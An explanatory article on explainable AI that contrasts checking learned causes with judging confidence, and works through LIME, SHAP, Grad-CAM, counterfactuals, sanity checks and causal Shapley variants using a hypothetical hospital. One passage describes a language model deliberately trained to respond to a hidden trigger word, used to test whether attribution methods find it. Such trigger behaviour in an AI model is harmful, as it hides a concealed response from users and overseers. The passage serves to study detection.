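# Why explain a model's output? Checking causes and judging confidence

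## The two reasons for asking why

Explainable artificial intelligence is a research field that develops ways to show people why a machine learning model produced a particular output. Such a model's behaviour comes mostly from training on past cases with known answers, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. A feature is one piece of input that the model uses, such as a patient's age or a region of an image. The output may be a category, a quantity or a probability. A large model can have many millions of internal numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from them. An explanation is information that comes with the output and is meant to show why the model produced it.

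People ask for explanations mainly to check whether the relationships the model learned reflect real causes and to judge how far to rely on a given output.

Both concerns arise in a hypothetical hospital that trains a model to estimate the risk that a patient who has just had a chest scan will need intensive care within two days. The features include age, oxygen level, blood pressure and the scanner's serial number, which nobody meant to include but which every scan file contains. The hospital has a fixed scanner in the radiology department and a portable one that nurses wheel to patients who are too ill to move. Of 1,000 past patients, 200 were scanned on the portable machine, and 80 of those (40%) went on to need intensive care. Of the 800 scanned on the fixed machine, 40 did (5%). Because of this difference, a scan from the portable machine raises the trained model's risk estimate.

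Developers usually judge a model by its test accuracy, which is how often it is right on past cases held back from training. Here those cases come from the same hospital and the same two scanners, so the serial number works as well on them as it did in training. A high score confirms that the pattern exists in the hospital's records, but it doesn't show whether the pattern would hold if staff used the scanners differently, or which future patients the model will get wrong.

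Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, described a classifier that was accurate for the wrong reasons. It labelled newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. Explanations of single outputs showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism group. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traced the demand for explanations to this kind of mismatch between what a test score measures and the consequences of mistakes once a model is in use.

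### Two questions about causes

"Why did this patient get a high risk?" can be a question about the model or about the world. The question about the model is which features produced the output. Anyone with access to the hospital's model can investigate this by changing only the serial number and checking whether the output changes, which it does. The question about the world is whether the portable scanner makes patients need intensive care. It doesn't, since a patient scanned on the other machine would be just as ill.

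The scanner is linked to the outcome because how ill the patient already was influences both which scanner the staff choose and whether intensive care follows. A variable that influences two others and so makes them vary together is a confounder. The serial number is a false cue, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data without being a cause or a stable sign of it.

The words "stable sign" are there because a good predictor need not be a cause. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with lung cancer in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. Smoking is a cause of the cancer, while an infection that shows up on a chest X-ray is a consequence, but one that accompanies the disease in much the same way in every hospital. Marks that technicians put on X-rays may also go along with cancer, but this practice differs between hospitals, so only the marks are a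 false cue. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) gives another example: wet ground helps to predict tomorrow's weather because it carries information about today's, even though wetting the ground with a hose will not make it rain.

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) separates questions about the model from questions about the world, and warns that common explanations sound causal, which leads people to mistake statements about the model for statements about the world. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) argues that even a model's response to a changed input rests on associations in its data, and supports a causal interpretation only under certain conditions, which unobserved variables can break. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) adds that even when a model uses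 only direct causes as inputs, changing one variable in the world may change others too. Giving a patient oxygen changes their breathing rate as well as their oxygen level, but editing the oxygen level in the model's input leaves the breathing rate the same.

Even the question about the model is hard to answer for images, because an image has no "serial number" field to edit. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays. They report results as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. From the image alone, one model identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.00, and another detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The team then built test sets in which the patients without fractures resembled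 those with fractures. Matching on patient traits such as age and recent falls lowered the fracture AUC to 0.67, and also matching on hospital variables lowered it to 0.52, no better than guessing. Reliance on false cues is common enough to worry about, but it is not inevitable. A different team's fracture model kept its AUC of 0.99 under the same treatment, though its dataset had fewer variables to match on.

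The matching step matters because a model can contain information that its outputs do not depend on. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) studied ten models that turn images of tissue into numerical summaries for other models to use. From one model's summaries, a simple classifier identified the medical centre with 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) stress in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* that such a result alone does not show reliance. Stronger evidence comes from manipulating the suspected cue or comparing the same tissue under different scanning conditions. De Jong's team also examined the errors of a classifier that works by comparing similar images. When it named the wrong cancer, the closest misleading images came from the patient's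 own centre more than 95% of the time for the worst model, against 20% by chance. The problem also appears in newer work. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) tested 20 models and found that those whose summaries put biology ahead of technical differences tended to lose less performance to such cues.

### Faithfulness and causal plausibility

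Suppose the hospital's model gives a patient a 40% risk entirely because of the scanner's serial number, and a doctor sees two competing explanations, one based on the scanner and the other on low oxygen and old age.

The scanner explanation has high faithfulness, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computed. The relationship it exposes has low causal plausibility, meaning that it fits poorly with what people know about causes in the world. The oxygen explanation makes medical sense but misdescribes the model. Many doctors would probably find it more convincing, but it is the harmful one because it hides the false cue.

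Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, score the two properties separately in *Evaluating Explainability*. They measure plausibility by how far an explanation agrees with human knowledge. For a heat map, which colours the regions of an image that influenced the output, that means how much it overlaps with the diseased area. They tested two heat-map methods on 150 synthetic mammograms in which they knew the position of every lesion, and one method's maps matched the lesions significantly better. Both methods were explaining the same model, so the difference must come from the methods. A low plausibility score is therefore hard to interpret, because a heat map can miss the lesion either when the model uses the wrong region or when the map misrepresents which region the model uses.

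### Two questions about confidence

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a model and trusting a prediction. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model needs to know how good it is overall, while a doctor at a bedside needs to know whether to act on its prediction for one patient. Test accuracy helps the hospital but is of little use to the doctor, because knowing that a model is right nine times in ten doesn't alone show which predictions are wrong.

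Lipton explains why it matters which cases a model gets wrong, as well as how many. Two models with identical accuracy can fail on different kinds of cases. If a model tends to fail only on cases that people also get wrong, handing control to it isn't expected to make results worse. If it fails on cases that people find easy, human supervision is always useful.

A confidence score is the probability that a model assigns to its own output being right. The hospital's risk estimate can be read this way, since a 5% risk amounts to 95% confidence that the patient will not need intensive care. Such scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. Among all patients with an estimated risk of 40%, for example, about 40 in every 100 should end up in intensive care. A well-calibrated model can still be useless, however. Wald and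 colleagues point out that a model which always outputs the average is perfectly calibrated on the population that average came from. In the invented hospital, it would give every patient a 12% risk, which is correct on average but doesn't help staff decide whom to watch.

### How the aims come apart

If the hospital's model used only the serial number, it would output 40% for the portable scanner and 5% for the fixed one, and those figures would exactly match the hospital's records. A doctor who cared only about how far to rely on the estimates would have no complaint.

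Then the hospital buys a new portable scanner and moves the old one to an outpatient clinic, where perhaps one patient in a hundred needs intensive care. The model still gives each of them a 40% risk. It hasn't changed, and it would still pass a calibration check on the old records. Sometimes using the model causes the change, as Lipton notes of a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because they had been getting more aggressive treatment.

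Conversely, a model may use only real causes, such as oxygen level and blood pressure, and still give a borderline patient a 50% risk because half of all such patients deteriorate for reasons that nobody measured. The score is accurate, but the doctor still does not know whether this patient will deteriorate, and no explanation of the model can supply the missing measurements. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* describes a hypothetical model that matches reality so well that its 15% is the true probability of a stroke for a patient with particular features. Even that figure does not show how the risk would change if a doctor changed one of those features.

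Checking a model's confidence can also help show whether it relies on false cues. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for a group of patients, and the true rate of illness among them is 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in another. Wald and colleagues treat the discrepancy as a warning of a false cue, since the same evidence implies different risks in different places. They also prove that, for simple linear models with normally distributed features, a classifier gives false cues no weight if it is calibrated in more than twice as many settings as there are false cues and the settings differ enough. Ruling out a single false cue would therefore take at least three hospitals. Real models are rarely so simple, and the number of false cues is usually unknown. The guarantee also concerns stability rather than causation, so the infection on the X-ray would pass even though it does not cause the cancer.

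### How researchers have listed the motives

Surveys give longer lists of reasons. Lipton names trust, causality, transferability (whether a model keeps working in new conditions), informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. Adadi and Berrada (2018), in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, give four purposes. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, summarise these as justifying a decision, controlling a system by finding its flaws, improving it, and discovering new knowledge. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list nine goals, adding confidence, accessibility, interactivity and privacy to Lipton's five.

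Several of these works discuss causality, but not always in the same sense. Lipton means causality in the world, and describes researchers who hope a model will suggest hypotheses, such as a link between smoking and lung cancer, that they can test by experiment. Vilone and Longo mean the link between a model's inputs and its predictions, and they say that testing hypotheses is not the job of explanation methods. A method advertised as causal may therefore not reveal anything about causes in the world.

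Causes and confidence are also not the motives that researchers state most often. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' table lists seven works under causality, fifteen under confidence, and more than a hundred under informativeness. But informativeness is a very loose category, covering almost any information that helps a person connect a model's answer with a decision. Much of that information is useful because it helps the person judge whether a pattern is real or an output is safe to act on.

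Some motives fall outside the two aims. A lending model could use real causes of default, be very well calibrated, and still treat a group of applicants illegally. A rejected applicant may want grounds for an appeal, and the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lipton argues that such an explanation must make claims that a person could show to be false, and must come with a way to change the decision if they are. Privacy and routine model improvement are also separate motives. The table by Barredo Arrieta's team lists people affected by a model's decisions as an audience for fairness and privacy, but not for causality or confidence.

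### Three questions to ask of any application

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), from an industrial working group on aircraft, trains and cars, divides the people who use explanations into ordinary users, developers and regulators. A driver who must take over from an automated car has only moments to understand which object prompted the car's action. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis needs to know why the model ranked it above the alternatives. In the invented hospital, a developer who sees "serial number" at the top of an explanation can delete the feature and retrain the model, while a nurse on a night shift can do little except distrust the output.

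*Can anyone test the learned relationship?* The hospital could scan a few patients on both machines and compare the estimates. If that isn't possible, developers can test the model on data from another site, but this is a weaker check and they often skip it. Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed 705 studies of medical imaging models. Of these, 173 (24.5%) had confirmed validation on independent outside data, and only ten reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

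Outcome feedback means telling users the correct answer after each case. Doctors on the hypothetical ward find out within two days who went to intensive care, so they can develop a sense of when the model errs. However, a warning that leads to successful treatment will look to them like a false alarm. In other work, users learn the answer years later or never, so they have to judge each output from the explanation, the confidence score and what they already know about the case.

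## How the main explanation methods work

Two explanation methods can give different numbers for the same output, and both can be correct. For example, suppose a hospital ward scores its patients with f = 2a + b + ab, where a is 1 if the patient's oxygen level is low, b is 1 if the patient is over 75, and each is 0 otherwise. Low oxygen adds two points, being over 75 adds one, and having both adds one extra point. Staff get an alert when the score is three or more.

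The patient has low oxygen and is over 75 (a = b = 1), so the score is 4. With low oxygen alone the score would be 2, with old age alone 1, and with neither 0. The patient with neither is the baseline, the reference input with which a method compares the case. The extra point for ab belongs to neither feature alone, and the methods differ in how they treat it.

The scores computed below describe how the formula arrived at 4, not the probability that the alert is right. They would be the same even if the formula were useless for predicting who needs intensive care. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) covers explainability and uncertainty in separate chapters. It puts pointing out the cancer in a scan under explainability, and detecting that a self-driving car has entered an unusual environment under uncertainty.

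### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues exposed the faulty newsgroup classifier with a method they developed, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain the model's output for one case, LIME runs the model on altered versions of that case. It doesn't need access to the model's internal numbers. It alters a text by deleting random sets of words, and an image by greying out patches of similar pixels. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, with one slope for each word or patch. The fit gives each version a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the version's distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets, so versions closer to the original count for more. The slopes are the explanation, usually for only a handful of features so that people can understand them. An explanation that gives each feature a score is called a feature attribution.

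The ward patient has only four possible versions, so the program can use them all. Let D² be the number of features that differ from the original, and let q be the weight of a version with one difference. A version with two differences then has weight q², and the best-fitting slopes are 2 + 1/(1 + q) for oxygen and 1 + 1/(1 + q) for age. If σ is very large, all versions count equally (q = 1) and the slopes are 2.5 and 1.5. At q = 0.5 they are about 2.67 and 1.67, at q = 0.1 about 2.91 and 1.91, and as q shrinks towards 0 they approach 3 and 2. Those limits are the points this patient would lose if only one feature changed, 4 − 1 = 3 for oxygen and 4 − 2 = 2 for age. The slopes therefore depend on σ, a setting of the explanation method, even when the patient and the model stay the same.

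LIME is mainly meant to help people judge how far to rely on a single prediction or, through a selection of explained predictions, on the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues also hoped it would expose false cues, such as a patient ID number that happens to predict the diagnosis. LIME leaves out the interaction, because a pair of slopes cannot represent the fact that the extra point requires both features. Even with equal weights, the fitted formula is off by 0.25 on each of the four outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling users how well the formula fits. They also concede that greying out patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", since the tone isn't in any one patch.

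### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The method SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treats the features as players and divides up the difference between the case's output and the baseline's. The calculation adds features to the baseline one at a time, notes how much the output rises when each one joins, and averages over every possible order. Oxygen adds 2 points if it joins first and 3 if it joins after age, so its Shapley value is 2.5. Age adds 1 if it joins first and 2 if it joins after oxygen, which gives 1.5. In general, the value φᵢ of feature i is

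φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features other than i. |S| is the size of that set, and f(S) is the output when the model receives only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, it is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up exactly to the output minus the baseline, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee these properties. For a patient who scored 4, for example, slopes near 3 and 2 add up to about 5. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if different weights replace the ones based on distance,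 and they called this version Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP matters in practice because calculating Shapley values exactly requires an output for every combination of features, and 30 features have more than a billion combinations.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the model's output over the values that the feature might have taken. Its baseline is therefore normally the model's average output. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, so the average includes impossible patients, such as a toddler with an adult's weight.

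Lundberg and Lee had both aims, since they mention appropriate user trust as well as understanding "the process being modeled". The calculation concerns only the model, and applying its results to the world requires the further assumptions built into causal versions of Shapley values. Shapley values also don't show how the features combine. The formula 2.5a + 1.5b would give this patient the same output and the same Shapley values as the ward's formula, but being younger would lower the patient's output by only 1.5 points, compared with 2 under the ward's formula.

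### Gradient heat maps

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly. If a and b could take any value, the gradients for the ward patient would be 2 + b = 3 and 1 + a = 2, the same numbers that LIME approaches with its narrowest weighting. For an image, a single backward pass through a neural network gives a gradient for every pixel, and colouring each pixel by its gradient produces a heat map.

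Gradients can mislead where the output has levelled off. If a patient is already so ill that slightly worse oxygen makes no difference to the score, the gradient for oxygen is zero, however much oxygen contributed. Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the case. For the ward patient, it gives 2.5 and 1.5, the same as the Shapley values.

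Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), *Grad-CAM*, works on convolutional networks, which pass many small pattern detectors over a picture. Each detector produces a coarse grid that records where its pattern appeared. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last layer that still keeps track of position and computes the gradient of the chosen category's score for every cell. The average gradient over grid Aₖ becomes that grid's weight αₖ, and the heat map is

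max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map has only 14 × 14 cells, so the program stretches it to cover the image. The maximum sets negative values to zero, so the map shows only evidence for the category. In a chest scan, a patch of healthy lung that lowered the estimated risk would stay blank.

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to find the causes of failure in weak models and to give users appropriate trust in models about as good as people. A heat map is suitable for quickly checking that the model is using the right part of the picture. But as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) stresses, it does not show what in that region drives the decision. A bright patch over a lung could reflect a tumour, a scar or a technician's mark. To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied their map by a sharper one from Guided Backpropagation and named the product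 Guided Grad-CAM.

### Counterfactual explanations and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, rather than scoring features. The standard example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. An applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. A program finds these explanations by searching for the input closest to the original that produces a different output.

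Setting either feature to 0 cancels the ward patient's alert, since normal oxygen would give a score of 1 and a younger age would give 2, both below the threshold of 3. These two explanations are equally valid, and neither shows that oxygen has the higher Shapley value. If the features could take fractional values, a (oxygen) would have to fall below 2/3 or b (age) below 1/2 to cancel the alert, so oxygen would need the smaller change. That ranking depends on how the program measures distance, and there is no fixed rule for how many years of age equal one point of oxygen.

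Wachter and colleagues mainly wanted to help the person affected understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, rather than to check causes or judge confidence. They say explicitly that a counterfactual requires no knowledge of causes in the world. They give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn, where the counterfactual "if not a Capricorn, then not trusted" would be true of that belief. The method shows nothing about the model beyond the few changes it reports, and those may be changes nobody could make, such as the ward patient becoming younger.

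Retrieving similar cases gives users precedents. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers before it produces an output, so a program can compare the new patient's list with those of past patients and return the closest matches and their outcomes. For the ward patient, it would find other people over 75 with low oxygen. If six out of ten had needed intensive care, a doctor would have a rough check on the alert. This makes the method most useful for judging how much to rely on an output. It doesn't show which features made the cases similar, and they may match on a false cue, as the tissue images in de Jong's study often did.

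### Models that people can read directly

All the methods so far examine a model after training. *Interpretable Machine Learning* contrasts this with building a model simple enough to read directly. This makes the explanation more accurate but can make the predictions less accurate.

A generalized additive model is of this kind. It learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

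y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

When a model has a separate curve for each feature, people can plot the curves to see how the model uses each feature. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, describe a model with 56 components that predicts death from pneumonia. Its age curve is low and flat for young patients, climbs steeply after 67, jumps at 86 and drops sharply after 100. Weld and Bansal suspect that doctors treat patients less aggressively in their late eighties and more aggressively once they reach 100. The curve is faithful because it is part of the model, but it probably reflects hospital care as well as the biology of ageing.

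A purely additive model cannot reproduce the ward's formula, because the extra point depends on two features together. Versions that allow terms for pairs of features can match it exactly and would show 2a, b and ab separately, so nobody would have to decide how to split the extra point. These models are mainly useful for checking what has been learned. A doctor who finds an implausible curve can redraw it or set it to zero. The models work best with a moderate number of features that mean something to people, such as age or blood pressure. Readers cannot follow hundreds of curves, and a curve for a single pixel would mean nothing to them.

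### Baselines and unstable scores

Changing the baseline can greatly change an attribution. If the reference is a patient over 75 with normal oxygen, instead of a younger one, the ward patient's Shapley values become 3 for oxygen and 0 for age. Both sets of values are correct, but the first explains why this patient scores higher than a healthy younger person, and the second explains why the patient scores higher than most people on a geriatric ward. A doctor who sees only "age: 0" could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the model ignores age.

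SHAP's averaging can also lead it to assign importance to the wrong features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which a single feature determines the output for a given case, but SHAP gives that feature no importance and assigns importance to irrelevant features.

Scores may also change even when the case stays the same. LIME draws its altered versions at random, so a second run can produce a different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined this source of error. More samples reduce this instability, but they can't remove the instability caused by overlapping features. Suppose two blood tests carry nearly the same information. Retraining on slightly different records may then turn a model that relies mostly on test A into an equally accurate one that relies mostly on test B. A faithful ranking of the features has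 to change with the model, so one that stays fixed must either misdescribe one of the two models or leave the two tests unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general, computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features overlap like this.

### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output end. If a heat map stays the same after every layer has been randomised, it cannot be showing what the original network had learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images,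 so its heat maps ought to differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the team randomised. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, so someone judging by eye could have taken the map for a sensible explanation. In Selvaraju and colleagues' own study, Guided Grad-CAM had helped untrained users pick the stronger of two networks, so a method can help users and still fail these checks.

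In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) extended the investigation to 30,000 small image classifiers that shared one design but had different training settings. They measured how much changing a setting, such as the training algorithm, altered the prediction for an image and its heat map. If heat maps reflect predictions, the two should change together. For gradients and Integrated Gradients, they changed together only moderately. The team then shuffled the predictions and recomputed the maps to separate the settings' influence through the prediction from their direct influence on the maps. All four methods fell further short of an ideal explanation, defined as one that simply repeats the prediction, in the more accurate models. Grad-CAM, which had passed the earlier checks, was among the methods whose maps depended mostly on the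 settings.

That ideal is a strict standard, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. The networks were also tiny, with about 5,000 internal numbers each. The study is stronger evidence that heat maps are a poor guide to a model's prediction than that they misdescribe how the model works.

Newer models show the same weakness. *FedXCrop* (2026) repeated the randomisation check on a network that recognises crop diseases. After randomising the final classifying layer, it found a correlation with the original maps of 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad had also located the diseased spots on the leaves better, so the more plausible maps depended less on what the classifier had learned. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from a method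 called SplitLRP had a correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers were randomised, though the paper cautions that checks which start from the output end have shortcomings.

### Recent tests of faithfulness

Passing a randomisation check shows that an explanation depends on the model, but not that it is accurate. Accuracy is hard to test because, as the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, there is normally no true attribution to compare with. Researchers instead build models whose behaviour they already know, or change the input and measure how the output changes.

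In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand, each with one known behaviour. Almost every explanation method was exact on a simple weighted sum. When some features cancelled the effects of others, the average squared error was 0.06 for Shapley values estimated by sampling, 0.18 for LIME and 0.47 for Kernel SHAP, which is supposed to estimate the same Shapley values. The tests also uncovered a fault in a widely used software library. Correcting it reduced one method's average error from 63 to zero. A user of the library could not have detected the fault from the explanation.

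Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tested nine methods on trained models. For pictures, they removed one part of a bird's silhouette at a time, such as the beak or a wing, and used the change in the model's output as the measure of that part's true importance. They also turned the outlines into time series and ran a separate test on tables of numbers. For four of the methods, the table gives the average similarity between the method's scores and the true importance, where 1 is a perfect match.

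| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |

No method did well throughout, but some of the differences come from the set-up. Kernel SHAP had only 25 samples per image, and in the time series it had to treat every time step as a separate feature. The gradient's score of 0.98 for tables is even less surprising, because "true importance" there meant the effect of lowering a feature by one small step, which is almost the definition of a gradient. By that standard, the correct values for the ward patient would be in the ratio 3 to 2, so correctly computed Shapley values of 2.5 and 1.5 would count as slightly wrong.

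The faithfulness of SHAP and LIME on real data varies with the dataset. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used a faithfulness score on which random attributions get about 0. For models of Californian house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. For models of wine quality, with 11 correlated chemical measurements, they scored only 0.29 and 0.31. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of artificially changing those features. The sizes of the scores had a correlation of less than 0.3 with the sizes of the effects. The scores had no reliable relationship with the direction of the effects, so a high score was weak evidence that a feature mattered and no evidence of whether it pushed the output up or down.

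*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) also gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. It covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores always add up to the output minus the baseline, and whose scores for a sum of two models are the sum of each model's scores. The theorems show that, for models as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether the model relies on a false cue. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether the ward patient's alert depends on oxygen, a nurse could enter a normal oxygen level and see the score fall to 1.

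One of Lee and colleagues' experiments partly supports this advice. They trained a language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, then measured what share of each method's attribution fell on that word. Deleting one word at a time and watching the output scored 1.00, compared with 0.67 for sampled Shapley values, 0.37 for LIME and 0.04 for Integrated Gradients. With a second version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, deletion still scored highest, but only 0.08.

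## When a feature's score can be read as a cause

A faithful attribution can still mislead people about the world. The risk is small with the scanner's serial number, which obviously can't make a patient ill. It is greater with a medical measurement that the model is right to use, but whose score can give a false impression of how the measurement relates to the disease.

### Observing a value and setting it

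A causal graph is a diagram of which variables affect which. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, define it as a graph whose arrows stand for direct causal effects and never form a loop. In the invented hospital, the severity of a patient's illness affects both the choice of scanner and the need for intensive care:

scanner ← severity → intensive care

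Suppose 240 of the 1,000 past patients were severely ill, half of those needed intensive care, and nobody else did. Staff used the portable scanner for 160 of the severely ill patients and 40 of the others, so 80 of those 200 patients (40%) needed intensive care, as in the records. If staff had scanned everyone on the portable machine, the same 120 patients (12%) would have needed intensive care.

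The 40% comes from observing which scanner was used, and the 12% comes from setting it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(intensive care | portable) is 40%, while P(intensive care | do(portable)) is 12%. When someone sets a variable, its usual causes no longer affect it, so the arrows into it are removed from the graph. Here, removing the arrow from severity to scanner also removes the association between scanner and intensive care.

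### A feature that only cancels noise

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one region of the brain. The model also uses a second sensor, placed over an unaffected region, that picks up only noise. If s is the seizure signal and d is noise that reaches both sensors, the readings are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly.

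Suppose a patient has s = 2 and d = 3. The readings are x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, and the output is x₁ − x₂ = 2. In a linear model, each feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, x₁ gets +5 and x₂ gets −3. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give these numbers. A deletion test gives a consistent result, because replacing x₂ with zero raises the output from 2 to 5.

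The scores are faithful, but x₂ contains no information about s. If the signal had been 10 with the same noise, x₂ would still have been 3 and its score −3. A doctor would therefore be wrong to take the −3 as evidence against a seizure. Deleting x₂ as irrelevant would also be a mistake for a developer, because x₁ alone would put the signal at 5 instead of 2. A feature like x₂, which has no information about the outcome but cancels noise in another feature, is called a suppressor.

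One remedy is to score each feature by how much it varies with the model's output across the data. If s and d are unrelated, only x₁ varies with the output, so x₂ gets zero. Gjølbye and colleagues extended this idea to non-linear models with PatternLocal. It fits a simple formula around one case, as LIME does, then measures how each feature varies with that formula's output among similar training cases. They tested it on a problem where the answer depended on two signals, while a third feature contained only noise. LIME, Kernel SHAP and gradients all gave the noise feature substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

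PatternLocal needs the training data but no causal graph. It can remove a suppressor from an explanation, but without a causal graph it can't tell a false cue from a cause. In the hospital's records, for example, the serial number varies strongly with the model's output, so PatternLocal would still give it a high score.

### Breakfast and diabetes

Suppressors also arise when two causes share an effect. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. Both the breakfast and the disease raise the glucose reading:

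G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

Here G is glucose, C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes, breakfasts average 60 grams of carbohydrate, and breakfast size is unrelated to whether a patient has diabetes.

Suppose the glucose reading is 140. If we don't know what the patient ate for breakfast, the estimated chance of diabetes is about 61%. If we learn that the patient ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, the estimate falls to about 2%, because the breakfast accounts for most of the high reading. Among patients with the same glucose, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, even though patients in general show no such link. Statisticians call a common effect such as glucose a collider, and they call the misleading association collider bias.

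Shapley values include this association. Adding breakfast first leaves the estimate at 15%, but adding it after glucose lowers the estimate by 59 percentage points. These two changes average to about −30 points for breakfast, and the same calculation gives glucose about +17. A reader could easily mistake the negative score for evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Using breakfast in the model is still correct, because anyone interpreting the glucose reading should take the meal into account.

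Martin and Haufe correct the score by treating the feature of interest differently from the others, which they call its context. Their cc-Shapley ("causal context") values keep the usual averaging over orders but change the quantity averaged to

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

In the formula, we observe the feature Xⱼ but set the features in its context S. Setting glucose to 140 removes the arrows from breakfast and diabetes into glucose, so breakfast no longer helps explain the high reading, and its score is zero. Nothing in the graph affects breakfast, so setting it gives the same result as observing it, and the glucose score stays at +17 points.

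After the correction, the scores no longer add up to the output minus the baseline. This patient's estimate of 2% is 13 points below the average, but the cc-Shapley scores add up to +17. The score for glucose isn't a causal effect, because diabetes raises glucose and not the reverse. Martin and Haufe compare their method with do-Shapley, which counts only effects on the real outcome and gives both features zero. A cc-Shapley value therefore shows what a feature indicates about the outcome once the misleading associations are removed, which is useful for diagnosis but doesn't show what to treat.

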